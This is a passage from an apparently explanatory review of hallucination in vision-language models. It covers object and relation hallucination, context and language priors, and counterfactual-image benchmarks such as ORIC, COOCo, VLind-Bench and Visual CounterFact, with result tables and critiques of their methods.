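Models also make mistakes about how objects relate to each other. For *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024) wrote 11,651 yes-or-no questions about relations such as riding, holding and standing on. They used photographs from outside MSCOCO so that the models were less likely to have trained on them. All four models did worse on relations than on objects in the same set of photographs. LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.2% of the questions about relations correctly and 78.3% of those about objects, and Qwen-VL scored 79.2% and 86.6%.

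Wu and colleagues examined three kinds of co-occurrence that might explain LLaVA-1.5's errors. A relation can co-occur with another relation (standing in dirt with swinging a bat), with a subject (cooking with a chef), or with an object (riding with a bicycle). In the cases they plotted, LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to report an absent relation if it often co-occurred with the subject, the object or another relation in the image. For example, when shown a person holding a hair dryer without using it, the model answered that the person was drying her hair.

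Another possible explanation for these errors is that relations are harder to see. To tell whether someone is riding a bicycle or walking beside it, a model has to work out where the person's legs are, whereas a wheel may be enough to recognise the bicycle. Relations are also rarer in the training text. MSCOCO captions contain about 2.1 million object words and 0.8 million relation words, so models may have learned less about relations.

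One of the examples is harder to explain by poor vision. Given a picture of a cat in a soccer kit with a ball, LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a soccer player was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when asked about a cat. The picture was the same, so the words of the question made the difference.

### Questions that assume the object is there

Khayatan and colleagues built a benchmark called HalluScope to compare the effect of co-occurrence with the effect of a question's wording. They chose the absent objects by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two objects appear together than they would by chance:

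PMI(a, b) = log [p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose forks and knives each appear in 10% of pictures, and both appear in 6%. By chance they would appear together in 1%, so the ratio is 6 and the PMI is about 1.8. If people appear in 50% of pictures, and people and forks appear together in 5%, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. The raw counts for these two pairs are almost equal, but their PMIs differ because PMI corrects for how common the objects are. POPE's adversarial version doesn't make this correction.

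For each picture, the researchers summed each candidate object's PMI with all the objects in the picture. They chose the highest-ranked candidate that was absent according to an object detector, using a vision-language model to double-check doubtful cases. For a picture of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap. The benchmark includes questions about whether the picture contains a bat (which is there), a statue (a random absent object) and a baseball cap, followed by "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The right response is to point out that there is no cap.

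The table shows the percentage of correct responses on the 3,000 pictures whose candidate objects came from MSCOCO labels.

| Model | Object present | Random absent object | Likely absent object | Question assumes likely object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
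| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from question wording and learned co-occurrence rather than poor vision, since the models did well on objects that were present and on random absent ones. The co-occurrence explanation is open to question. Ruling out a statue at a baseball game takes little visual skill, but telling a batter's helmet from a cap may require accurate vision. The researchers also calculated PMI from the benchmark's own pictures, not the models' training data, so the scores show which objects usually go together but not what each model learned. The absence checks were automatic, so some of the "absent" objects may be in the pictures.

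The last column is stronger evidence. Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly said the likely object was there in 13.2% of pictures, but in 40.7% it accepted a question that assumed the object was there. So in at least 27.5% of pictures, it correctly said the object was absent when asked directly but still accepted the false assumption. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figure is at least 48%. Poor vision can't fully explain these cases, because the models had enough information to answer correctly.

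However, these extra errors don't measure the language prior in the strict sense. The word "cap" in the question is new information, like the false passages that Barua and colleagues put into prompts, and a model may accept it because its training rewarded answering questions as asked. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to reject more than 80% of these false assumptions, which also suggests that the errors came partly from how the model had learned to respond.

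### The model's own earlier words

As a model writes a description, more and more of its input is text it wrote itself. If words create expectations, hallucinated objects should become more common towards the end. Rohrbach and colleagues found this pattern even in the short captions of 2018, where hallucinated objects came at position six on average in sentences of nine words. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in the longer descriptions of newer models, as did *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025).

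Longer descriptions also contain a higher proportion of errors. When Li and colleagues asked the model mPLUG-Owl for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its average output grew from 36 to 99 words, and the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. Greater length alone would be expected to increase the number of errors, but not the error rate per object.

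*Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) links this rise to the image's declining influence. It measures how much the image changes the model's probabilities at each object word. In the first fifth of a description, the image had a large effect and hallucinations were rare. After that, its effect dropped sharply and hallucinations became more common.

At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A description usually starts with large, obvious objects, such as the table and the plates. The objects left for later are small, hidden or doubtful, and a model would make more mistakes about these even if its earlier words had no effect on it.

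Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself was responsible. They cropped pictures to about a third of their area, and separately added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for further details. In both tests, hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the response. The more true description they added, the earlier the hallucinations came. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model pushed to give a complete answer runs out of objects it can recognise and starts adding ones that would fit. This agrees with the simpler explanation, since both changes leave the model with fewer obvious objects to describe. But the added sentences also give the model more text to base its predictions on, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

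Rohrbach and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a single word. They ran one network normally and then again with the names of absent objects blocked, so the two captions were identical up to the first hallucinated object. The remaining words differed 47.3% of the time. Some of these changes were further hallucinations, as when a false "cat" led to a false "chair". The picture was the same in both runs, so the hallucinated word must have caused the difference, though a different word can also change the rest of a sentence for grammatical reasons.

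Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, looked for signs of this influence inside three older models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, used attention weights, which determine how much information a network takes from each earlier token when it processes the current one. The weights for each token add up to 1. Their Prelim Attention Score is the total weight on the words the model has already written, measured in the network's first layer. ("Prelim" is their name for those words.)

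When one hallucinated object and one real object are picked at random, the hallucinated one has the higher score about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore a good warning sign of hallucination, and computing it takes no extra runs of the model.

It is much less clear that the score identifies the cause of hallucinations. Because the weights add up to 1, more attention to the model's own words means less attention to everything else. Low attention to the user's instruction detected hallucinations almost as well as high attention to the model's own words (84.7% against 84.8%, averaged over the three models), and low attention to the picture reached 82.1%. The score may also partly reflect position, because words near the end of a description have more earlier words to attend to, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues compared their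 method with five others, but none of those uses position alone, so we can't tell how much attention improves detection beyond what position provides.

A second measure in the same study tests the picture's role more directly. The researchers kept the model's earlier words but replaced the picture with a series of other pictures, then compared the object word's average logit across these with its logit for the real picture. This comparison is close to the image term in the formula for the language prior. It distinguished hallucinated objects from real ones 82% of the time, because the real picture usually raised the logit less for a hallucinated object than for a real one. If models had mostly mistaken one thing for another, such as a reflection for a fork, we would expect the picture to raise the false object's logit too. Many of these models' hallucinations therefore seem to have had little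 support from the picture.

Another finding by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the picture still matters. They gave models five different prompts for each picture and recorded which absent objects the models mentioned. Objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30% of the hallucinations, so most recurred when the prompt changed. Either something in the picture suggested them, or the models add the same common objects to almost any description.

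Co-occurrence counts can't show whether a model invents an object because of the words it has already written or because of the scene in the image, since objects that are often mentioned together also tend to appear together. When a model has written "two plates and a knife", the photograph usually shows them too, so how often forks appear with knives would predict an invented fork in either case.

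## Experiments with objects in unexpected scenes

Suppose the kitchen photograph, with its plates and knife but no fork, also shows a toy train on the windowsill. A researcher can ask a model "Is there a fork?" and "Is there a train?" A model that relies on what kitchens usually contain will say "yes" to the fork and "no" to the train. Both questions are necessary because a model that always says "yes" gets the train right, and one that always says "no" gets the fork right.

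Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) used this design in *ORIC*. In one of their examples, GPT-5 overlooked a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. For a pilot study, they took 50 questions from POPE, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. They kept the pictures and correct answers but replaced the objects in the questions, choosing present objects that suited the scene less and absent objects that suited it more. For a baseball field, "baseball bat" became "vehicle", and for a rural scene with a cow, "truck" became "sheep".

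They scored the answers with macro F1. For each of the two answers, precision is how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and recall is how often it gives that answer when it should. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Flipping a coin scores about 50, and always giving the same answer scores 33.

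Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 49 of 50 original questions correctly but only 30 of 50 new ones. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but 50 questions give only a rough estimate of its size, since 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 72%.

Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the pictures didn't change, but the pilot changed how hard the objects being judged were to identify as well as how expected they were. A bat in a batter's hands may be much easier to see than a vehicle behind the field, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck.

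### The full benchmark

ORIC-Bench has 1,000 MSCOCO pictures and 2,000 questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones. To find unexpected present objects, the researchers ranked the annotated objects in each picture by area and took candidates from the smaller half. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, asked whether each candidate would also be in the picture, and kept those for which it answered "no".

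To find objects that were absent from a picture but likely in such a scene, they used CLIP to find the most similar other picture. They then used CLIP to score how well the names of absent objects matched that second picture, and chose the highest-scoring names. For one picture, these were "oven", "microwave" and "spoon".

The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found only six faulty ones. That rate is low for likely but absent objects in MSCOCO, since Neuhaus and Hein found many of POPE's labels for such objects to be wrong or doubtful. Still, bad labels probably don't explain the results, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.63 on 200 questions that the researchers relabelled, close to its score on the whole benchmark.

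The table compares five vision-language models and two object detectors. The last two columns show percentages for the ORIC questions. GPT-5's figure in the last column is calculated from its overall recall, because the published figure doesn't match the rest of its results.

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC | Present objects recognised | Absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 | 75 | 85 |
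| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 | 71 | 87 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 | 72 | 82 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.13 | 74.37 | 82 | 68 |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.66 | 64.78 | 49 | 82 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 84.99 | 72.48 | 92 | 55 |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 86.53 | 72.02 | 63 | 81 |

The five vision-language models are almost level on POPE but up to 15 points apart on ORIC. Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 missed more objects than they falsely reported, while LLaVA-1.6 did the opposite. Emu3-Chat, which has no separate vision encoder, missed half of the objects that were present. This fits the fork calculation, in which expectations matter most when the visual evidence is weak. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to the strongest current ones.

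### Hard to expect or hard to see?

ORIC takes its present objects from the smaller half of the objects in each picture, so models might miss them simply because they are small. Small objects make up 45% of the present objects in ORIC and 28% in POPE, while large objects make up 14% in ORIC and 37% in POPE.

Li and colleagues therefore compared recall within each size class. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 80% of the small objects in POPE but 70% of those in ORIC. The figures were 90% and 78% for medium objects, and 96% and 85% for large ones. The other three models they tested this way also had lower recall on ORIC in every size class.

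We estimate from these figures that the mix of object sizes explains roughly a fifth of the gap in recall between POPE and ORIC. Qwen3-VL-8B recognises about 89% of present objects on POPE and 75% on ORIC. If ORIC had POPE's mix of sizes, the model would recognise about 78% of them. The same calculation for GPT-5 also gives about a fifth.

The researchers conclude that the unexpected setting matters more than the object's size, but size is only part of visibility. An object that doesn't belong in a scene is often in the background, like a car behind a baseball field, where it may be blurred or half hidden. The questions about absent objects have a similar problem, because CLIP picks names that match a similar picture, and some of the things named may look like an object that is really there.

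### Painting objects into scenes

Researchers have more control when they choose which object to put into the picture. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, started with 2,241 photographs of everyday scenes, of which 1,862 remain in the final dataset. They used an image-editing model to replace one object in each, such as a laptop in an office, with others of similar real-world size. They measured how well an object fitted the scene by comparing word vectors for the object and the type of scene, and included objects with low, medium and high fit. As a control, they also replaced objects with new ones of the same kind, such as one laptop with another.

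They then marked the object's position and asked models to name it. Averaged over all models, accuracy was about 80% for both the original objects and new objects of the same kind, so the editing itself had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy was about 50% for objects with high fit and 40% for those with medium or low fit.

Most of the drop from 80% to 40% therefore happened even when the new object suited the scene. The replacements came from a much larger vocabulary than the everyday originals, so they may have been harder to name. Only the last 10 points or so can be due to how well the object fitted the scene.

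Merlo and colleagues also covered the object, the scene or both with random noise. Across models, obscuring the scene helped most with objects that fitted it poorly, which they take as evidence that the scene distracted the models. But in the one small model for which they give full figures, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, heavy noise on the scene left accuracy on these objects almost unchanged (37.6% without noise and 37.7% with it). Moderate noise on the scene also raised this model's accuracy on the original objects from 83.7% to 88.9%, even though those objects fitted the scene. The noise may simply have made the marked object stand out.

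Comparing noise on the object alone with noise on the whole picture measures the effect of the scene more cleanly, because the object is equally obscured in both cases and only the scene differs. The table shows this small model's accuracy, in percent, with the heaviest noise. It includes results for VISIONS, a set of unedited photographs of real rooms in which people had placed a fitting or unfitting object.

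| Object | No noise | Noise on object only | Noise on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| COOCo, original | 83.7 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| COOCo, same kind | 85.5 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| COOCo, low fit | 37.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| VISIONS, fitting | 37.9 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| VISIONS, unfitting | 22.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

When the object was hard to see, a clear scene reduced accuracy on objects that fit the scene poorly, though in VISIONS this difference comes from only two photographs. A context prior predicts such a drop, since the model would name something that usually belongs in the scene. The effect on objects that fit the scene is less certain. In VISIONS, a clear scene helped, and the model named 24 of 330 obscured objects with one and 3 without. In COOCo, a clear scene helped slightly with the original objects and hurt slightly with new objects of the same kind.

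### Networks that don't generate text

These failures are evidence of a context prior rather than a language prior. The question "Is there a train?" has the same words, and therefore the same language prior, whether the photograph shows an office or a station, so any difference in results between the two scenes must come from the picture.

Li and colleagues also tested two object detectors on ORIC. Given the name of an object, a detector marks the regions of a picture that match it and gives each one a confidence score. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.25 as a "yes". Both detectors did worse on ORIC than on POPE, even though a detector writes no sentences and so can't be following the usual wording of a description.

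The researchers also tested one detector and four vision-language models with absent objects picked at random. The detector, Grounding DINO, wrongly reported 14.5% of the random objects and 47% of the likely ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 2.9% and 16.1%. The detector's error rate rose by more percentage points, but it also reports objects more readily to begin with. Using likely objects instead of random ones multiplied the odds of a false report by about 5 for the detector and by about 5 to 10 for the vision-language models. The effect is therefore similar in size with and without a component that generates text.

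These detectors still learned from text, because they match regions of a picture to words. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie et al., 2026) included networks with even less exposure to language. Co-DINO is a detector that recognises a fixed list of 80 categories. DINOv3 is an encoder that learned from about 1.7 billion pictures without labels or captions, and the study added a simple classifier to it. The study sorted real photographs by whether an object appeared with its usual neighbours or unusual ones. Co-DINO scored 5.4 to 9.5 points lower with unusual neighbours, depending on the version, and DINOv3 scored 8.6 points lower. CLIP and its open counterpart OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, scored 9.5 and 11.0 points lower. The tests use different scoring scales, so these numbers don't show which type of network is affected most.

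Photographs of objects with unusual neighbours may also be harder for other reasons. To control for this, Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 artificial scenes with every object in plain view. They tested a version of DINOv3 that they had trained further on MSCOCO. It scored above 90 when the object was alone, 88.6 when the object had four neighbours that usually go with it, and only 48.0 when it had four that don't. The gaps were smaller for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the only model in the study that generates text, and didn't grow with the number of neighbours.

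They also changed the training pictures by pasting in objects cut at random from other photographs. This shrank DINOv3's average gap on the artificial scenes from 22.2 points to 4.3. The gap on real photographs shrank less, from 5.5 points to 3.7. This training did not use the captions, so the network must have learned much of its expectation from which objects appeared together in pictures.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the background instead of the neighbours. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds, ranging from closely related to unrelated. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the background became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points overall. The models included convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier that learns from pictures and category labels.

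Models can also identify an object from its background alone. The researchers erased the objects from the photographs and ran six of the models on what remained. The models predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible categories.

Bersch and colleagues measured how related an object and a background were by comparing the internal category vectors of ten image classifiers. By this measure, accuracy fell steadily as the object became less related to the background. Measures built from separately trained image encoders gave the same result, which makes it less likely that the measure worked only because it came from classifiers similar to those tested. Measures based on language, such as CLIP's text vectors, didn't produce the same steady decline, which suggests that the classifiers' expectations follow visual resemblance more than associations between words. On some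 backgrounds, mostly human environments, accuracy rose as the object became less related.

So a network can acquire a context prior without learning to generate text. A vision-language model's context prior could still come from images, text or both, because the model has also learned about kitchens and offices from text.

### Guessing the scene from a single object

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can infer a scene from a single object. They cut objects out of photographs, placed each one on a grey background, and asked LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B which of eight scenes it came from, including a kitchen, a bathroom and a forest.

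LLaVA chose the right scene for 58.6% of the objects and InternVL for 53.4%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable, since a chair could come from several rooms. Both models scored about 85% when any scene in which the object appeared in the dataset counted as correct. The models did best with objects that are common in one scene and rare in the others.

The same knowledge is available from words alone. For each vision-language model, Vilas and colleagues tested the related text-only language model, giving it the name of each object instead of the picture. With the more lenient scoring, Qwen3-14B scored 94%, higher than InternVL with the picture, and Vicuna-13B scored 79%, lower than LLaVA. The comparison somewhat favours the text-only models because they received the correct name, while the vision-language models had to recognise the object first.

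A particular error is difficult to trace to language or vision. For example, a model may have learned from recipes that forks go with plates, and apply this when it recognises plates in a photograph. The association would come from text, but the picture would trigger it. A text-only run would miss this association unless the question mentioned plates, because it measures only what the question's words trigger.

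Another result suggests that a model can infer the scene from the picture without naming the object correctly. In a separate question, the researchers asked the models to choose the object's name from eight options. The seven wrong options were objects typical of the other seven scenes, so a model that reasoned from a wrong name would tend to choose the wrong scene. But when LLaVA chose a wrong name, it still chose the right scene 42% of the time, and InternVL did so 31% of the time. Shape, colour or texture may have been enough to suggest a scene such as a kitchen.

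The researchers also compared how well the models named objects with and without the rest of the photograph. LLaVA did better without it (71% against 62%), and InternVL did better with it (91% against 76%). The researchers conclude that the background distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. However, a model shown the whole photograph could rule out wrong options because they don't suit the scene, so InternVL's higher score may come partly from elimination rather than from seeing the object better.

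### How people compare

People also rely on context to recognise objects. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people had trouble recognising objects in unexpected settings, including one on rapid categorisation. Merlo and colleagues cite studies showing that people have more difficulty processing objects that don't belong in a scene. A person who sees a kitchen only briefly might also miss a toy train in it.

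The effect can almost disappear, though, when the task is simple and the pictures are clear. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list every object they could identify in 200 artificial scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it had no neighbours and in 97.3% of scenes where its neighbours never appeared with it in MSCOCO, so the objects were visible enough to recognise. DINOv3's rate fell from 98% to 67%. The human ratings used an early version of the scenes. Neither ORIC nor COOCo timed people on the questions it gave to models.

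Unexpected objects can also attract attention. Merlo and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked more at objects that fitted a scene very well or very badly than at those in between. They found a similar pattern in LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, whose attention weights on correctly named objects were lowest when the fit was moderate. They also found that the model gave more attention to objects that didn't fit the scene even when it named them wrongly, so a lack of attention to that part of the picture can't explain those mistakes.

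## Experiments with images that contradict familiar facts

Researchers can show a model a picture that contradicts something it has learned, such as a blue banana or a dog with five legs, so that a model answering from memory will be wrong. This creates a sharper conflict than a picture that is only unusual, such as a toy train in a kitchen.

### Two pictures for every question

This design developed from attempts to fix the early datasets of questions about pictures. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning*, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began "How many" in the original VQA data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced a balanced version of the dataset that gives each question two pictures with different answers, so a network that ignores the pictures can get at most one of the two right.

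All the networks tested did significantly worse on the balanced data, which suggests that they had relied on the wording of the questions. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because telling two similar pictures apart requires more precise image recognition.

Balancing one dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned elsewhere, such as that bananas are yellow. Researchers test these expectations with counterfactual images, which they alter or generate to contradict a familiar fact.

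### Questions with an obvious answer

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions that people could answer with some confidence before seeing a picture, such as which tall animal has the longest neck. Each question in their benchmark, ViLP, comes with three pictures. One matches the expected answer, in this case "giraffe". The researchers used image generators to make the other two, which show a different answer, such as an elephant or a camel with a very long neck.

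In the formula for the language prior, the first term strongly favours "giraffe", and the image term has to outweigh it. To check the first term, the researchers gave GPT-4o the questions without pictures. It gave the expected answer to 92% of them and never gave the correct answer when that answer was unexpected. To check the image term, they tested people with the pictures. People answered 98% of the unexpected cases correctly, so the generated pictures were clear enough to answer from.

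GPT-4o answered 66.17% of the unexpected cases correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the models, at 70%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 35%. All three scored far below people, but GPT-4o would have scored zero using only the text, so the image determined its answer in about two thirds of the cases.

The prior may not explain all of the remaining errors. In the main version of the test, each question follows a sentence stating a fact that points to the expected answer. If the prior were the main problem, removing this sentence should help. It did help LLaVA-1.5-13B, which rose to 42%, but GPT-4o fell to 56%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence had clarified what the question was about. If so, GPT-4o made some of its errors without the sentence because it misunderstood the question. The scoring also penalises any answer longer than one word. Cambrian-1-8B scored only 9%, but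 62% of its answers were longer than one word, and the researchers judged 59% of those longer answers to be right in substance.

The researchers also blurred and pixelated the pictures. Scores on the unexpected cases fell quickly, as we would expect. But the models also got only about half of the expected cases right, and GPT-4o did worse on them than it had with no picture. According to the formula, a useless picture should leave the prior unchanged, but these models seem to have treated the degraded pictures as evidence.

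### Checking what a model knows and sees

A model can fail on an altered picture because it lacks knowledge of the familiar fact, can't recognise what the picture shows, or doesn't give answers that contradict common sense. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a series of tests to try to rule out these explanations before attributing a failure to language priors. One of its pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. In each test, the model labels one true statement and one false one, and passes only if it gets both right, so random guessing would pass a quarter of the time.

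- Knowledge: given an ordinary picture of the statue, the model must say that, by common sense, it holds a torch and not a sword.
- Perception: given the altered picture, the model must say that the statue is there and that an umbrella is not.
- Willingness: given the altered picture and a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword, the model must accept this. The prompt tells it to forget common sense.
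- Final test: the model must do the same from the picture alone.

The final test counts only the items on which a model passed all three checks. The benchmark has 302 altered facts and 2,274 altered pictures, which three graduate students reviewed. The table shows the percentage of items passed, and its last column shows the results of the final test without the checks.

| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Willingness | Final test | Final test, no checks |
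|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4V | 90.1 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 58.6 | 73.5 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 |

The checks change the weaker models' results considerably. LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B look equally bad without the checks, but LLaVA passes almost three times as often as InstructBLIP when they are included. LLaVA also failed the willingness check 59% of the time, even though the prompt included a sentence about the sword. Better use of the image may not fix a model's failure to accept a fact stated in text.

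The perception check is too easy for its purpose. It tests whether the model recognises the statue, but the final test depends on the object in the statue's hand. A model that mistakes the sword for a torch would pass the check and fail the final test, and Lee and colleagues would attribute the failure to its language prior. Some altered facts are also hard to draw. On items about weight, GPT-4o passed 61% of the final tests and OmniLMM-12B passed none, perhaps because a picture can't directly show how heavy something is.

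The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o already passed about 90% of the final tests in VLind-Bench, so the benchmark leaves little room to measure progress in newer models.

### Counting legs, stripes and chess pieces

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) object that the questions in these benchmarks steer models towards the familiar object or fact by mentioning it. They asked neutral questions instead, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Most of their pictures show a well-known subject with one small change. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The table shows the average percentage of answers that were correct, and the average percentage that would have been correct for the unaltered subject.

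| Subject | Change | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered elements, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 |
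| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

A seventh task used optical illusions, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Across all seven tasks, the models averaged 17% correct and gave the expected wrong answer 76% of the time.

As a control, the researchers showed the models unaltered versions of all the subjects except the grids, which the researchers had invented. All five models answered every question correctly. This confirms that the models had learned the familiar facts, but it doesn't show that they could count, because a model can answer that a Go board has 19 lines each way without counting them.

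A second control suggests that counting is part of the problem. Vo and colleagues removed the surroundings, for example by cutting the subject out of a photograph, or redrew the subject so that it looked less familiar. The share of expected wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 17% to 38%. Other wrong answers therefore replaced about half of the expected ones that were lost. Recognising the subject had biased the models towards the familiar number, but they often miscounted even without that bias.

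To test whether words have the same effect, the researchers kept the pictures the same and named the subject in the question, for instance by changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle". Average accuracy across the two models tested this way fell from 18% to 14%. The largest drop was o4-mini's on chess pieces, from 44% to 16%. Naming the subject made no difference on animals, but accuracy there was already close to zero.

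The patterned grids show that an expectation can come from the image itself instead of from training, which makes it closer to a context prior than to a language prior. In these grids, the number of dots or marks in each cell follows a rule, except in one cell. The researchers had just invented the patterns, so the models couldn't have memorised them, yet 43% of the models' answers matched what the surrounding cells suggested.

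Larger models were not clearly better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the expected wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version. But in VLind-Bench, the larger InstructBLIP model relied on its prior much less than the smaller one. Larger models may have stronger priors about familiar facts but also be better at following instructions to set them aside, and only VLind-Bench included such an instruction in its standard prompt.

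The two newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok-4 (both from 2025), averaged 31% and 18% accuracy. GPT-5 counted 85% of the chess pieces correctly, but only 5% of the animals' legs. Grok-4 gave the expected wrong answer less often than the older models (54% of the time), but most of its other answers were also wrong. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may overstate how often current ones fail.

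### Could the models see the extra leg?

People can count the legs of the altered animals when they have enough time to look. In a test by Vo and colleagues, 78 participants counted the legs correctly in 50% of the altered pictures after 0.2 seconds and in 94% after two seconds. Even with the shortest viewing time, they did far better than the models. A model can also find the legs, since Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, got 74% of the animals right.

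The logos are a less fair test. At first, o4-mini could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background. The researchers then deliberately made the task harder by placing the logos on shoes and cars. The five models averaged 0.4% on the car emblems, which are small, and 17.6% on the shoes. Even Moondream-2B scored 17% on the logos as a whole. The surroundings may have triggered the familiar answer, but they also made the details harder to see.

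Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using the output of the vision encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier was right 95% of the time, while the full model performed at chance and almost always answered "four". They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. However, the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where guessing gives 50%. No familiar fact suggests how many rectangles there should be, so a prior can't explain all of this model's failures.

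Another experiment distinguishes a bias toward the expected answer from an inability to count. The researchers showed o4-mini examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With this help, o4-mini gave the expected wrong answer 13% of the time, down from 97%, but it counted correctly only 8% of the time, and most of its answers were wrong in some other way. GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. But because it had seen a five-legged example, it could have inferred "five" from the hint without counting.

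Misunderstanding the question does not appear to be the main cause of the models' errors, although someone who asks how many legs "this animal" has could be asking about the species. When Vo and colleagues wrote "Count the legs of this animal" and used similar wording for the other subjects, accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 16.5% for the "How many" questions. Explicitly telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

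### When the picture wins

In other experiments, the picture usually overrides the familiar fact. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made pictures of things such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry, mainly to study how a network internally handles the conflict between picture and fact. Their dataset, Visual CounterFact, contains 575 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures for colour and 877 for size.

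To make the colour pictures, the researchers collected photographs of objects on white backgrounds and asked LLaVA-NeXT which colours were likely for each object. They then picked a new colour from the five least likely common colours, leaving out any that looked similar to the original. They used an image-segmentation program to mark the object's outline, then changed the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. For the size pictures, they chose objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold, reversed their relative sizes and lined them up on a dashed line so that the one shown smaller wouldn't look farther away.

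The models answered questions about the picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and questions about objects in general, such as "What color are most strawberries?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models with 7 billion parameters. In the last column, the correct answer is the familiar one.

| Model and property | "This", ordinary picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", altered picture |
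|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, colour | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, size | 89.9 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98.2 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 23.2 |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

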